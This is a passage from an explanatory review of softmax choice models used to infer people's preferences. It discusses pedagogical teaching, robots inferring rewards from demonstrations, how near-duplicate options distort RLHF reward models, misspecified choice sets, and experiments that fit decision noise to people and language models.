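The learners in this experiment had to consider why the teacher made each choice as well as what happened. Suppose a teacher switches on variable 1 twice, and all three variables come on both times. Variable 1 might cause both of the others, or it might cause variable 2, which then causes variable 3. A teacher of the second structure would probably have switched on variable 2 once to show that it affects variable 3. Learners who believed they had a teacher did lean towards the first structure. When the results were surprising, such as when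 a variable failed to come on, only learners who had earlier played the teacher drew the inferences that the model predicts. People who had taught first also came closer to the model in the rectangle experiment. People who haven't just taught may find it hard to work out why a teacher made a particular choice.

Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, fitted α to each teacher instead of fixing it at 1. They asked 151 people to make ten-bead necklaces that each had to teach three short patterns of beads. The teaching model explained the necklaces better than a random choice among all the valid ones, and adding a preference for showing the patterns one after another from the left improved the fit further. In a second experiment, 295 learners identified more patterns from the model's necklaces than from random ones, and the most from necklaces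 made by people. The model picks the necklaces that would best inform an ideal Bayesian learner, but human teachers seem to also know something about how people read a string of beads.

### Demonstrations, rules and categories

A teacher can also show a whole course of action. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) compares people doing a task with people showing someone else how to do it. In its model, the doer follows the softmax rule at each step, and an observer infers the reward from the path. The teacher picks a path with probability proportional to the observer's resulting belief in the true reward, with that belief raised to the power α.

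In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Those showing a partner the goal's location approached it from the more informative direction an average of 1.8 times out of 3, compared with 1.1 for those only collecting the reward. They did this even though arriving at the goal already revealed its location.

In the second experiment, 58 people crossed grids of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points. The doers took efficient routes. The showers detoured over several safe colours and sometimes looped back across them, revisiting 1.4 squares on average, compared with 0.1 for the doers. The detours made no detectable difference to the points they won. The researchers then ran the paths through a standard program for inferring rewards, which treats every path as an ordinary attempt at the task. It recovered the rewards better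 from the showers' paths than from the doers', so a learner can benefit from teaching even if it assumes that the teacher is only doing the task.

Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, studied harder concepts. They had 39 people teach four rules about strings of text, such as "exactly five digits". For each rule, the teachers wrote between 1 and 13 strings and marked whether each one fitted. Many of the strings that didn't fit were near misses, often made by slightly altering one that did, such as 12345 followed by 1234. A pair like this helps show the learner where the rule stops applying. The teachers marked 6.6% of the strings wrongly.

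Ouyang and Frank gave these lessons to two programs, each of which chose among three candidate rules. One took the lessons literally, and the other was built on the assumption that the teacher was trying to help. The second program usually gave the right rule a higher probability, in one case 80% against 25%. But the two did equally well at α = 1, the value Shafto and colleagues used, and Ouyang and Frank suggest that real teachers may have a higher α. They also suspect that a wrongly marked string does more damage to a learner who expects help, because that learner looks for a reason behind every string.

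The best exemplar also depends on how many others are shown with it. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, showed 24 adults three categories of invented creatures. Each category ran smoothly from one extreme form to another, and participants picked one, two or three creatures to teach it to a trainee. When they picked one, they chose the middle creature most often, but only 26% of the time, and they chose each extreme 12.5% of the time. When they picked two, they most often chose the two extremes, and when they picked three, they most often chose both extremes and the middle.

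Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with several rules for picking exemplars, using neural networks to measure how similar the creatures looked. Picking the most typical creatures one by one matched people's choices poorly. The rules that matched best scored the whole set, either on how well it covered the category or on both coverage and how much its members differed from each other. They didn't test the model of Shafto and colleagues, but the popular choice of three resembles the short, medium and long lines in Shafto and colleagues' experiment.

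A learner that treats each pick separately can badly misread a set like this. Suppose it believes that the chooser values typical creatures most and picks each one independently by the softmax rule. If the chooser deliberately picks the two extremes, the learner will infer a low β, because under its assumptions a careful chooser would have picked two creatures near the middle.

### Mistaking a choice for a lesson

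When the chooser is teaching, a learner that expects to be taught can learn much faster. In simulations for *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), a learner that expected teaching and was paired with a teacher mastered its goals about twice as fast as a literal learner paired with an ordinary demonstrator. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), Yuan, Zhou and colleagues designed a learner that assumes its teacher chooses examples by the softmax rule, where an example's utility is how much it would help the learner. They proved that, under mild assumptions, this learner learns faster than one that ignores the teacher's intentions.

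Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the learner is wrong about whether the chooser is teaching. In their example, a robot watches a person's route to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is also allowed, someone who is just walking takes each route equally often, while someone who is teaching always takes the grass. This is the earlier case of concepts A and B, with the pavement as item 1 and the grass as item 2.

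Suppose the robot initially gives a ban a probability of 50% and then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot raises that probability to 67%, while one that assumes the person is teaching becomes certain of a ban. The certain robot will be wrong a third of the time if the person was simply walking. If the person was teaching, the literal robot correctly suspects a ban but is less confident than it could be.

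To compare the two mistakes, we give the robot a penalty equal to the square of the probability it assigns to the wrong answer, so confident errors get the largest penalties. This table shows the average penalty.

| The person is | The robot assumes | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | 0 |
| Teaching | Simply walking | 0.06 |
| Simply walking | Simply walking | 0.17 |
| Simply walking | Teaching | 0.25 |

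Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations come in this order, allowing for ties, in any task where the person and the robot have the same payoff. The proof has three steps. First, when the person is teaching, the robot that expects teaching does at least as well as the literal one, because it responds optimally to a teacher. Second, when the robot is literal, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, because teaching means adjusting one's behaviour to help that robot. Third, when the person isn't teaching, the literal robot does at least as well as the one that expects teaching, because it responds optimally to that person.

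Wrongly assuming that people are choosing literally therefore does less harm than wrongly assuming that they are teaching, but the literal assumption isn't better for every group. Assuming that people are teaching gives the best result when they are and the worst when they aren't. In the grass example, it has the lower average penalty if more than 60% of people are teaching.

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths people had taken across the coloured tiles in the second experiment by Ho and colleagues. The literal robot was clearly better at inferring the rewards from people who were just doing the task. It was also slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though that difference could be due to chance. The robot that expected teaching did better when the researchers simulated people who followed the teaching model exactly, so its problem with real teachers was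 that they didn't behave like the model.

One reason is that some people in the teaching group hardly taught at all. The teaching model was a better description than the literal model for only 70% of the group. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell only to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's. Real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too. A model that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour predicted people's paths far better than a model of either alone, yet the robot inferred the rewards no better when it used this model.

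Milli and Dragan explain that predicting choices well and inferring the reasons for them are different tasks. They construct an example in which the model that better predicts people's choices is worse for inferring what they had in mind. In that example the learner also wrongly assumes that two concepts are equally common, and the less predictive model happens to compensate for this error. The example proves that such a reversal is possible, but not that it happened with the coloured tiles.

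These results seem to conflict with those of Ouyang and Frank, whose program usually did better when it assumed a teacher had chosen its examples. But their program had only three rules to choose from, and its list of what a teacher might show came from lessons written by real people. The robots in Milli and Dragan's test used a formula for how people teach. Assuming that a teacher chose the examples probably helps only when the learner has a good idea of what lessons look like in that task.

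In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give a different reason to favor the robot that expects teaching, which is that a person can steer it more easily. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The first of two possible shapes needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Under the literal assumption, a robot with initial belief b in the first shape can raise that belief to at most 2b/(1 + b) after seeing the person place a block at the side, however rational it thinks the person is. A robot that starts at 25% therefore reaches only 40% and finishes the second shape. Placing a block on top also leads the robot to the second shape, so the person has no way to get the first.

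If the robot expects teaching, it takes a block at the side as a signal for the first shape and a block on top as a signal for the second. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this makes the robot more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. But someone who wants the second shape, doesn't know about the signal and happens to start at the side will get the first. This is the same mistake as inferring a ban from a walk on the pavement. How often it would happen depends on how people build, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test.

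## What goes wrong when exemplars are alike or the candidate set is mistaken?

Suppose a traveller takes the car half the time and a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Under softmax, the odds between the car and the red bus stay at 1 to 1 whatever else is available, and the two buses are equally good, so the traveller would now take each of the three a third of the time. The traveller seems much more likely to keep driving half the time and split the rest between the buses. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. Pitis calls it the main failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, a premise of the softmax derivation.

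Whether the prediction is wrong depends on where the randomness comes from. If the traveller misjudged each bus separately, a second bus would give bus travel another chance to seem best, so softmax's prediction would be right. But if they take the car because it is raining and the bus stop has no shelter, the rain counts against both buses equally, so adding a second bus doesn't change their choice.

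A learner who overlooks this can infer a preference where there is none. Suppose someone chooses among eleven equally good drafts, of which ten are near-copies of draft A and the other is draft B. The chooser treats the copies as one option, so they pick B half the time and each copy 5% of the time. Because B is chosen ten times as often as any one copy, a softmax learner concludes that β times B's advantage is ln 10, or about 2.3. Even if the chooser preferred A and picked one of its copies 80% of the time, each copy would get 8% and B would get 20%, so the learner would still rank B first. The learner would rank A first only if the chooser picked a copy more than ten times in eleven, or about 91% of the time.

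Pitis gives the converse case, in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of the same message. If the model follows softmax, it gives one of the paraphrases 91% of the time and the distinct answer 9% of the time. A softmax learner would correctly infer that all eleven answers were equally good, but a learner who counted the paraphrases as one option would wrongly conclude that their message was better. So a learner shouldn't correct for copies automatically, because some choosers, especially machines, treat each copy as a separate option.

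### Grouping similar options

One remedy is the nested logit model, which McFadden published in 1978. It sorts the options into groups, such as cars and buses, and splits the choice in two. Within group k, the chooser follows softmax with inverse temperature βₖ. The value of the group is the softened maximum of its members' utilities,

Vₖ = (1/βₖ) log Σ exp(βₖU(y))

and the chooser picks among groups by softmax on these values, with a separate inverse temperature μ:

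P(group k) = exp(μVₖ) / Σ exp(μVⱼ)

If μ equals every βₖ, this is ordinary softmax. If μ is smaller, a new option takes more of its share from its own group and less from the others. When one group has n equally good options and the other has just one, of the same quality, the odds of choosing the larger group are n to the power μ/βₖ. This table shows how often the chooser picks the single option.

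| μ/βₖ | Car against two buses | B against ten copies of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 44% |
| near 0 | 50% | 50% |

A learner who knows the groups and the ratio μ/βₖ can recover the true utilities from the choices. But someone has to define the groups first. This is easy for buses and much harder for essays, since an essay may share its argument with one candidate and its tone with another.

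Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, avoid drawing boundaries by measuring how similar every pair of options is. They wanted a model for robots that learn from people's movements, where the candidates form a continuum and nearly every movement has close neighbours. Their rule divides each option's softmax weight by its total similarity to all the candidates, including itself:

P(x) ∝ exp(βU(x)) / Σ s(x, y)

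The similarity s is highest for two options with identical features and falls towards zero as the features diverge. Ten exact copies of A each have their weight divided by ten, so together they count as one option and B has a probability of one half.

Bobu and colleagues tested the similarity rule on 77 people, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. Some saw one good path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% of them went left. The other 37 saw the same left path and three similar ones on the right. Softmax predicted that 23% of this second group would go left, and the similarity rule predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which is clearly different from the softmax prediction, but in a group this small the gap between 41% and 47.5% could be chance. A nested logit with μ/βₖ at about a quarter would fit the 41%. Perhaps people treat similar paths as partly one option and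 partly several.

Similar options also change how much a learner infers from each pick. In the example with ten copies of A, suppose the learner is deciding whether A is better than B by 3 or worse by 3, at β = 1. If the chooser treats the copies as one option, any pick is 20-to-1 evidence for the option picked. But a softmax learner treats a pick of one of the copies as only 3-to-1 evidence for A, because even a chooser who strongly prefers A is unlikely to pick that particular copy. It treats a pick of B as 135-to-1 evidence for B. Bobu and colleagues describe the same pattern in movements, where a softmax learner learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible movements and too much from an unusual one.

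In their simulations, the learner inferred preferences better when it used the rule that the simulated people followed, whether that was the similarity rule or softmax. The case for the correction therefore depends on people behaving as they did in the study of paths. Using the similarity rule also requires knowing which features people use to judge similarity. The rule still did better than softmax when the learner lacked two of those features, but the simulated people in that test followed the similarity rule.

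The researchers then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. The arm has too many possible movements to list, so the learner uses a sample of them as the candidate set. Bobu and colleagues drew ten different samples and checked whether the learner reached the same conclusion each time. In the laptop task, the similarity rule was more consistent than softmax when the samples contained 100 movements or fewer, and there was no difference at 300 or 1,000. When the learner pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, softmax was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues think this is because the few unusual demonstrations dominate the softmax inference whichever sample it uses. If so, its consistency is no reason to trust it. The study couldn't show which method was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

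### Copies in the training data of language models

Developers who train language models on human choices usually fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, by assuming that people choose by softmax. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, showed that near-copies can make the reward model score the less popular kind of answer higher. Suppose 60% of people like informative answers, 40% like concise ones, and everyone is indifferent between answers of the kind they like. Annotators each choose among two informative answers and one concise one. Each informative answer gets 30% of the picks and the concise one gets 40%, so the concise answer's fitted reward is higher by ln(4/3), about 0.29. A language model trained to maximise this reward will give concise answers. If the annotators had compared one answer of each kind, the informative one would have won 60% of the time and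 the reward model would have ranked them correctly.

The problem gets worse when the model being trained already gives mostly popular answers, because it also supplies the candidates. Let s be the share of its answers that are of the popular kind, and n the number it shows at a time. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, training ends up producing only the unpopular kind if the popular kind's support is below

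(s − sⁿ) / (1 − sⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ)

This threshold is the popular kind's average share of the candidates in sets that contain both kinds. If the two kinds had equal rewards, softmax would predict that people choose the popular kind in proportion to its share of the candidates, so choosing it less often than that looks like dislike. For pairs the threshold is always 50%, as it should be. With s at 80%, it is 60% for three answers and 66% for four, and it approaches 80% as n grows.

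To test this on a real reward model, the researchers used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and was instructed to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model's preferences matched about 70% of the test choices. After training on sets with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, they matched fewer than half, though the simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. This is expected, because three GPT-4 answers splitting 70% of the picks get about 23% each, less than the GPT-3.5 answer's 30%. The researchers say other prompts gave similar results, but no human annotators took part.

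Xu and colleagues suggest turning a pick from a larger set into several pairwise results, but this doesn't help if the picked answer is just counted as beating each of the others. In their example, each of the two informative answers would beat the concise one 30 times for every 40 losses, which gives the same wrong reward. A full ranking would help, because the 60% who like informative answers would rank both above the concise one.

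Similar answers can cause problems even when people compare only two at a time, depending on the training method. Inclusive learning, which is meant to make a model reflect the range of people's tastes, uses the log of the model's own probability of giving an answer as the reward. Suppose there are two kinds of answer and 60% of people prefer the first. The fitted model then makes each answer of the first kind 1.5 times as likely as each answer of the second. If there are 10 possible answers of the first kind and 100 of the second, the total probabilities are in the ratio 15 to 100, so the model gives the more popular kind only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase them.

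Pairwise comparisons can also mislead the standard method when annotators have different tastes. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) builds on an earlier finding that this method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A and C are even, and B beats C 65% of the time. These results could come from a mixed group but not from a single softmax chooser. A's average win rate is 55% and B's is 52.5%, so A ranks first. If we add a copy of C and everyone's preferences stay the same, A's average falls to 53% and B's rises to 57%, so B ranks first.

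Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving an answer less weight the closer it is to others in the data. An answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so a copy takes weight mostly from its original. They prove that adding a close enough copy then hardly changes the rewards. They also trained reward models on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art, while the weighted method's scores stayed roughly the same. They built this case to show the problem and don't know how often it arises in practice.

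*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) replaces the fitted reward with a maximal lottery, a voting method that picks an option, or a random mixture of options, that no alternative would beat in a majority vote on average. In a simulation with two options, standard training almost always chose the majority's favourite, but after the researchers added a third option, it almost always chose the other original option. The lottery chose the majority's favourite in both cases.

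Pairwise choices can't reveal whether people treat two options as alike. When the car, the red bus and the blue bus are equally good, every pair splits 50–50 whether or not the traveller thinks of the buses as one option. Only a choice among all three separates the two cases. The car is then chosen half the time if the traveller thinks of the buses as one option, and a third of the time if not. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues prove this more generally in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), for a probit model whose errors can be correlated across options. Infinitely many patterns of correlation fit the same pairwise data, but choices of the best of three options can identify the pattern. The number of choices that is enough to do this grows roughly with the square of the number of options.

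Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the correlated model on ratings of films, jokes and sushi. Given a person's ranking of four items, it predicted which of two others they would prefer. In the sushi data where everyone had ranked every item, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for softmax. For jokes, both were right 61% of the time. Correlation mattered more when choosing a menu. The two-item softmax menu had fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which mostly please the same people. The correlated model's menu replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which people disagree about, and more people then found a favourite on the menu.

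Larger sets are therefore more informative than pairs, but learners who apply softmax to them can do worse than they would with pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) trains language models on choices from larger sets. One version of its method uses the softmax rule, so copies in those sets should distort that version in the way Xu and colleagues describe. Nested logit would be a natural alternative, but Pitis wrote in 2026 that he knew of nobody who had developed it for RLHF.

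### Options the chooser never had

In these examples, the learner knows which options were available but counts them differently from the chooser. A learner can also be wrong about what was available. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

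The purchase is no evidence of which pack the shopper prefers, because someone who sees only one pack will buy it either way. But if the robot assumes β = 1 and thinks the two packs are equally likely to be the better one, by a margin of 3, it will take the purchase as 20-to-1 evidence that the shopper prefers the flashy pack. If the shopper overlooks the cheap pack every week, each purchase will multiply the odds by another 20.

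Transport researchers have the same difficulty. *Multinomial logit*, a set of EPFL lecture slides, notes that a traveller may have no driving licence or may not know that a bus service exists, and describes working out the set of options as tricky.

Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes by whether the learner's candidate set is too small, too large, or partly different from the real one, and by whether the best candidate was available to the person or the learner only assumed it was. They simulated a person who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava and always chose the best route available to them. For each kind of mistake, the table gives the learner's average regret over 24 cases. Regret is the reward the learner lost by using the wrong candidate set instead of the right one.

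| Learner's set | Best candidate really available | Best candidate only imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | 0.04 | impossible |
| Too large | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Partly different | −0.001 | 2.06 |

The first two figures in the middle column are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must be when the best candidate is in both sets. The person then picks that candidate whichever set they have, so swapping the two sets turns a learner whose set is too small into one whose set is too large, and turns every loss into an equal gain. The learner can gain because the wrong set sometimes happens to push it towards the truth. If both versions of each mistake are equally likely, the average regret is zero, though a single mistake can still cause large regret. The proof assumes the person never errs, so it doesn't cover a softmax chooser.

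The large figure in the bottom row comes from cases where the learner imagines better candidates and also leaves out the worse ones the person rejected. In one example, the person has only two routes, both poor, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The learner doesn't know about the other route, but thinks the person could have taken several shorter ones with less lava. The chosen route looks like the worst available, so the learner concludes the person likes lava and long routes.

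The same thing can happen with drafts. Suppose a chooser has two drafts, worth 1 and 0, and picks the first. At β = 1, this pick is 2.7-to-1 evidence for the true utilities over their exact opposite, which would make the best draft the worst. Now suppose a learner leaves out the rejected draft and wrongly includes two others, worth 2 and 3. For this learner, the same pick is 7.4-to-1 evidence for the opposite. If the learner adds the rejected draft but keeps the two imaginary ones, the evidence still favors the opposite, by 2.7 to 1.

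The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so the learner usually did no worse than it would have with the right set. The average of 2.06 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should assume a large candidate set, because they are then less likely to leave out options the person rejected. That seems sensible for avoiding the very bad cases, but the average gain of 0.04 from a set that is too large is too small to distinguish from chance. A large set also misleads the robot in the supermarket. The shopper saw only the flashy pack, but to the robot it looks like the worst choice they could have made.

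A realistic bias can have the same effect. In another grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to assume they should finish there. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The learner assumed the person had considered and rejected this route, and the learner's regret was 0.67.

A learner can sometimes discover that its set is too small, because the person may pick something outside it. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the learner then fall back on some safe behaviour. But no pick can reveal that an option in the set is imaginary. The person never chooses that option, and the learner takes this as a sign that they don't like it. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could check its candidate set with the person. In the supermarket, it would ask whether they had seen the other peanuts.

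## Do people and language models choose this way?

The softmax rule makes three predictions that can fail separately. The first is that errors become rarer as the utility gap grows, which holds up fairly well for people. The second is that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, which fails in some well-known experiments. The third is that if β is a property of the person and not of the situation, one value should fit that person's choices across different tasks. This has had few direct tests.

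### Costly errors are rarer

Testing the first prediction requires knowing the gaps, which researchers can work out in games played for money because the rules set the payoffs. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) replaced the perfectly rational players of game theory with players who make errors, usually by the softmax rule. A player's utility for each move is its average payoff against the other player's actual behavior, including errors.

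*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) describes a game in which two students each choose left or right. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. When the winner got 80 and the loser 40, both players chose each side about half the time. When the first player's prize for matching on the left was raised to 320, 96% of first players chose left, but only 16% of their opponents did. Standard theory predicts that the first player will still choose left half the time, because that is the only mix that keeps the opponent indifferent.

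With β = 0.05, the softmax version of McKelvey and Palfrey's model predicts 82% and 22%. For the first player, 82% is far better than 50%, but no value of β raises that prediction above 85%. The students played only once, so they couldn't learn how their opponents behaved. A first player who thought the opponent would choose at random would have expected an advantage of 120 from going left, compared with about 30 in the softmax prediction. The problem may therefore be the model's assumption that players predict each other correctly, rather than its account of their errors.

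People still make these errors when the stakes are high. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink and colleagues (2022) found that a model of this kind explained contestants' choices on the American television show *The Price Is Right*, once it allowed for their limited foresight.

A good fit is evidence for a model only if the model could have fit badly. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that the general version of quantal response equilibrium, which leaves the distribution of errors open, can fit any behaviour in a game where players move simultaneously. The softmax version is more restrictive, and the 96% result shows that it can fail to fit.

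### More time, higher β

If β reflects the effort that goes into a decision, it should fall when people have to hurry. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* tested this on 30 people recruited online. They had to colour three circles black or white so that at least one of them matched a circle in each of six surrounding patches. Only one of the eight possible colourings worked. Participants practised on four puzzles with ten seconds for each attempt. They then did 285 more trials on those puzzles and a fifth, with 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds per trial. They didn't know in advance how long a trial would last.

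For each person, this gave choice frequencies for five puzzles at three durations. The researchers fitted the model to all of these frequencies together, using only one set of utilities for each puzzle and one β for each duration. The fitted β rose by roughly the same amount each time the duration doubled, so each further gain in reliability took twice as much extra time as the one before. The researchers had to set the scale of β arbitrarily, so only this pattern is meaningful, not the individual values of β.

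A version of softmax that started from people's habits fit their choices better than plain softmax. As β approaches zero, plain softmax predicts that people pick all eight colourings equally often, but under time pressure participants fell back on the colourings they chose most often overall, especially the solution to the most common puzzle. The habit-based version had an average error of 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 for plain softmax, a significant difference. The researchers estimated the habits from the same choices they were trying to explain, so some of the improvement would have come from the extra flexibility. Still, the theory that thinking takes effort predicts this drift towards habit, and it means that a learner watching someone in a hurry should expect that person's usual choice rather than a random one.

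The experiment can't show that errors fell as the gap grew, because the researchers inferred the utilities from the choices. It offers limited support for the third prediction, since one β worked for all five puzzles at a given duration. But the puzzles were all of one kind, and the same person's choices required a different β when the duration changed.

### When a third option changes the odds

People violate independence of irrelevant alternatives even when no option is a near-copy of another. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) offered some participants $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. Other participants could also choose a second, less attractive pen. Hardly anyone chose it, but 46% of this group took the elegant pen. The odds of taking the elegant pen instead of the money rose from 0.56 to 0.88. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, in which adding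 a clearly worse version of an option makes people more likely to choose the original.

The same paper demonstrates the compromise effect, in which an option gains by becoming the middle one. Participants who chose between a $170 camera and a $240 camera split evenly. In a second group, which could also choose a $470 model, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. A softmax learner who saw only the first group's choices would infer that the two cheaper cameras were equally good, while one who saw only the second group's would infer that β times the $240 camera's advantage over the $170 one was log(57/22), or about 0.95.

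These results are harder to account for than the problem of the two buses. With nested logit or correlated errors, a new option can reduce some options' shares more than others, but it can never increase an existing option's share. The same is true of any random utility model in which the new option doesn't change the other options' scores. The elegant pen's share went up, so adding the second pen must have changed how people judged the elegant one.

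Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside such experiments. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found the attraction effect when products were described by numbers, but it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products. In the same year, Yang and Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 succeeded reliably. Huber, Payne and Puto, who had discovered the effect in 1982, replied that it appears only under certain conditions. For instance, people have to notice that one option beats the decoy, and they can't already strongly prefer one of the main options. *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* (Trendl, Stewart and Mullett, 2021) found no effect when people chose between films.

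Critics and defenders of the attraction effect both expect it to appear when a table of numbers makes it obvious that one option is worse than another, and to fade when the options are hard to compare. Essays and draft answers rarely come with such a table, so the effect may matter less for them than for cameras, although experiments on consumer goods can't settle that.

### Two at a time or all at once

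If other options distort a choice, it might help to show fewer of them. Das (2026), in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*, argues that shoppers choose better when they compare products two at a time and carry the winner forward. In the example, coffee is worth 8, juice 7 and tea 6. A shopper who sees all three may overlook the coffee and take the juice, but one who first compares coffee with tea, and then the winner with juice, ends up with coffee. The argument is theoretical, with invented utilities and no participants, and the example assumes people make no mistakes when they compare two drinks.

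Softmax makes the opposite prediction for this example. At β = 1, a chooser who sees all three drinks takes the coffee 67% of the time. In the sequence, coffee has to win twice, and it does so only 64% of the time. To see that this is general, let x and y be the odds of picking each of the other two options over the best one. The best option wins a single choice among all three with probability 1/(1 + x + y). If it is in the first pair, it survives both comparisons with probability

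1/((1 + x)(1 + y)) = 1/(1 + x + y + xy)

which is always smaller. The order matters, though. If the coffee enters last, it has to win only once, and its chance rises to 77%. Averaged over random orders, the sequence gives 69%, slightly better than showing everything together.

An experiment could therefore separate the two accounts by always putting the best option in the first pair. If people still chose better in sequence, it would probably be because they overlook options in larger sets, as Das supposes, or because their β is higher for pairs. Either explanation would undermine using one β for both comparisons and free picks from a large set.

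### People and language models on the same task

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) fitted the same choice model to people and language models. Players see four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. A player tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked at random, and then names the one that favours red. Forty-six people played 100 games each, and the language models played a text version.

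The researchers set the odds, so they could calculate from the evidence the probability that each button was the right one. Their model uses the logarithm of this probability as the utility. At β = 1, a player names each button with a probability equal to its probability of being right, and at higher values the player increasingly favours the most probable one. (In the paper, this parameter is κ, and β is used for memory.) The model also allows for forgetting, a preference for particular buttons and a tendency to repeat the last choice.

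The table gives the fitted β for the final answer. The next column gives the odds this implies of naming a button over one that is a third as probable, ignoring the model's other terms. The last column gives the β for choosing which button to test in the final round.

| Player | β, final answer | Odds for a button three times as probable | β, testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.7 | 6.5 to 1 | 1.7 |
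| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.67 | 2.1 to 1 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 2.1 | 9.6 to 1 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, low reasoning effort | 0.54 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, high reasoning effort | 1.6 | 5.9 to 1 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0 | 9.4 to 1 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.90 |
| Ideal player | 10.5 | 100,000 to 1 | 3.8 |

More reasoning raised β for the final answer in all eight models tested at both levels of effort, much as more time did for people doing the puzzles. Across 19 open models, the type of training explained 59% of the variation in this β, while the number of parameters explained 15%.

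One β would fit people quite well in both parts of the game, but it wouldn't fit the language models. At high effort, GPT-5's β was three times as large for naming a button as for choosing one to test. People lost 1.5 percentage points of success through poor testing and 5.8 through poor final answers. At high effort, the models lost an average of 5.1 points through poor testing and 2.9 through poor final answers.

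A chooser who followed softmax on the payoffs would look less decisive when testing buttons than when giving a final answer, because a bad test lowers the payoff less. So the difference between the two values doesn't necessarily mean that the models think less clearly while testing. Guiomar and colleagues, however, used beliefs rather than payoffs in the formula, and they assumed that β rises steadily during testing. The figure for people is a single value for a group whose success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%, so it may not describe any one of them.

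For people, the ideal player and every language model, the fitted model predicted new games better than a baseline based only on how often each player picked each button. This is a weak test, because the baseline ignores the evidence in the game. More convincingly, players simulated from the fitted models lost about as much through poor final answers as the real players did, with a correlation of 0.95. Softmax with beliefs as utilities, plus corrections for memory and favourite buttons, therefore describes these choices well. The corrections were sometimes large. At low effort, some language models strongly favoured the first button whatever the evidence, and plain softmax has no term for that.

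### Preferences that change with the task

β can carry over from one task to another only if the utilities do too. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. In three games against a scripted partner, the models decided how much to contribute to a common fund, how much to pay to avert a shared loss, and how heavily to use a shared resource. They also took 15 tests of preferences, ten established and five designed for the study, with questions such as how to divide money with a stranger.

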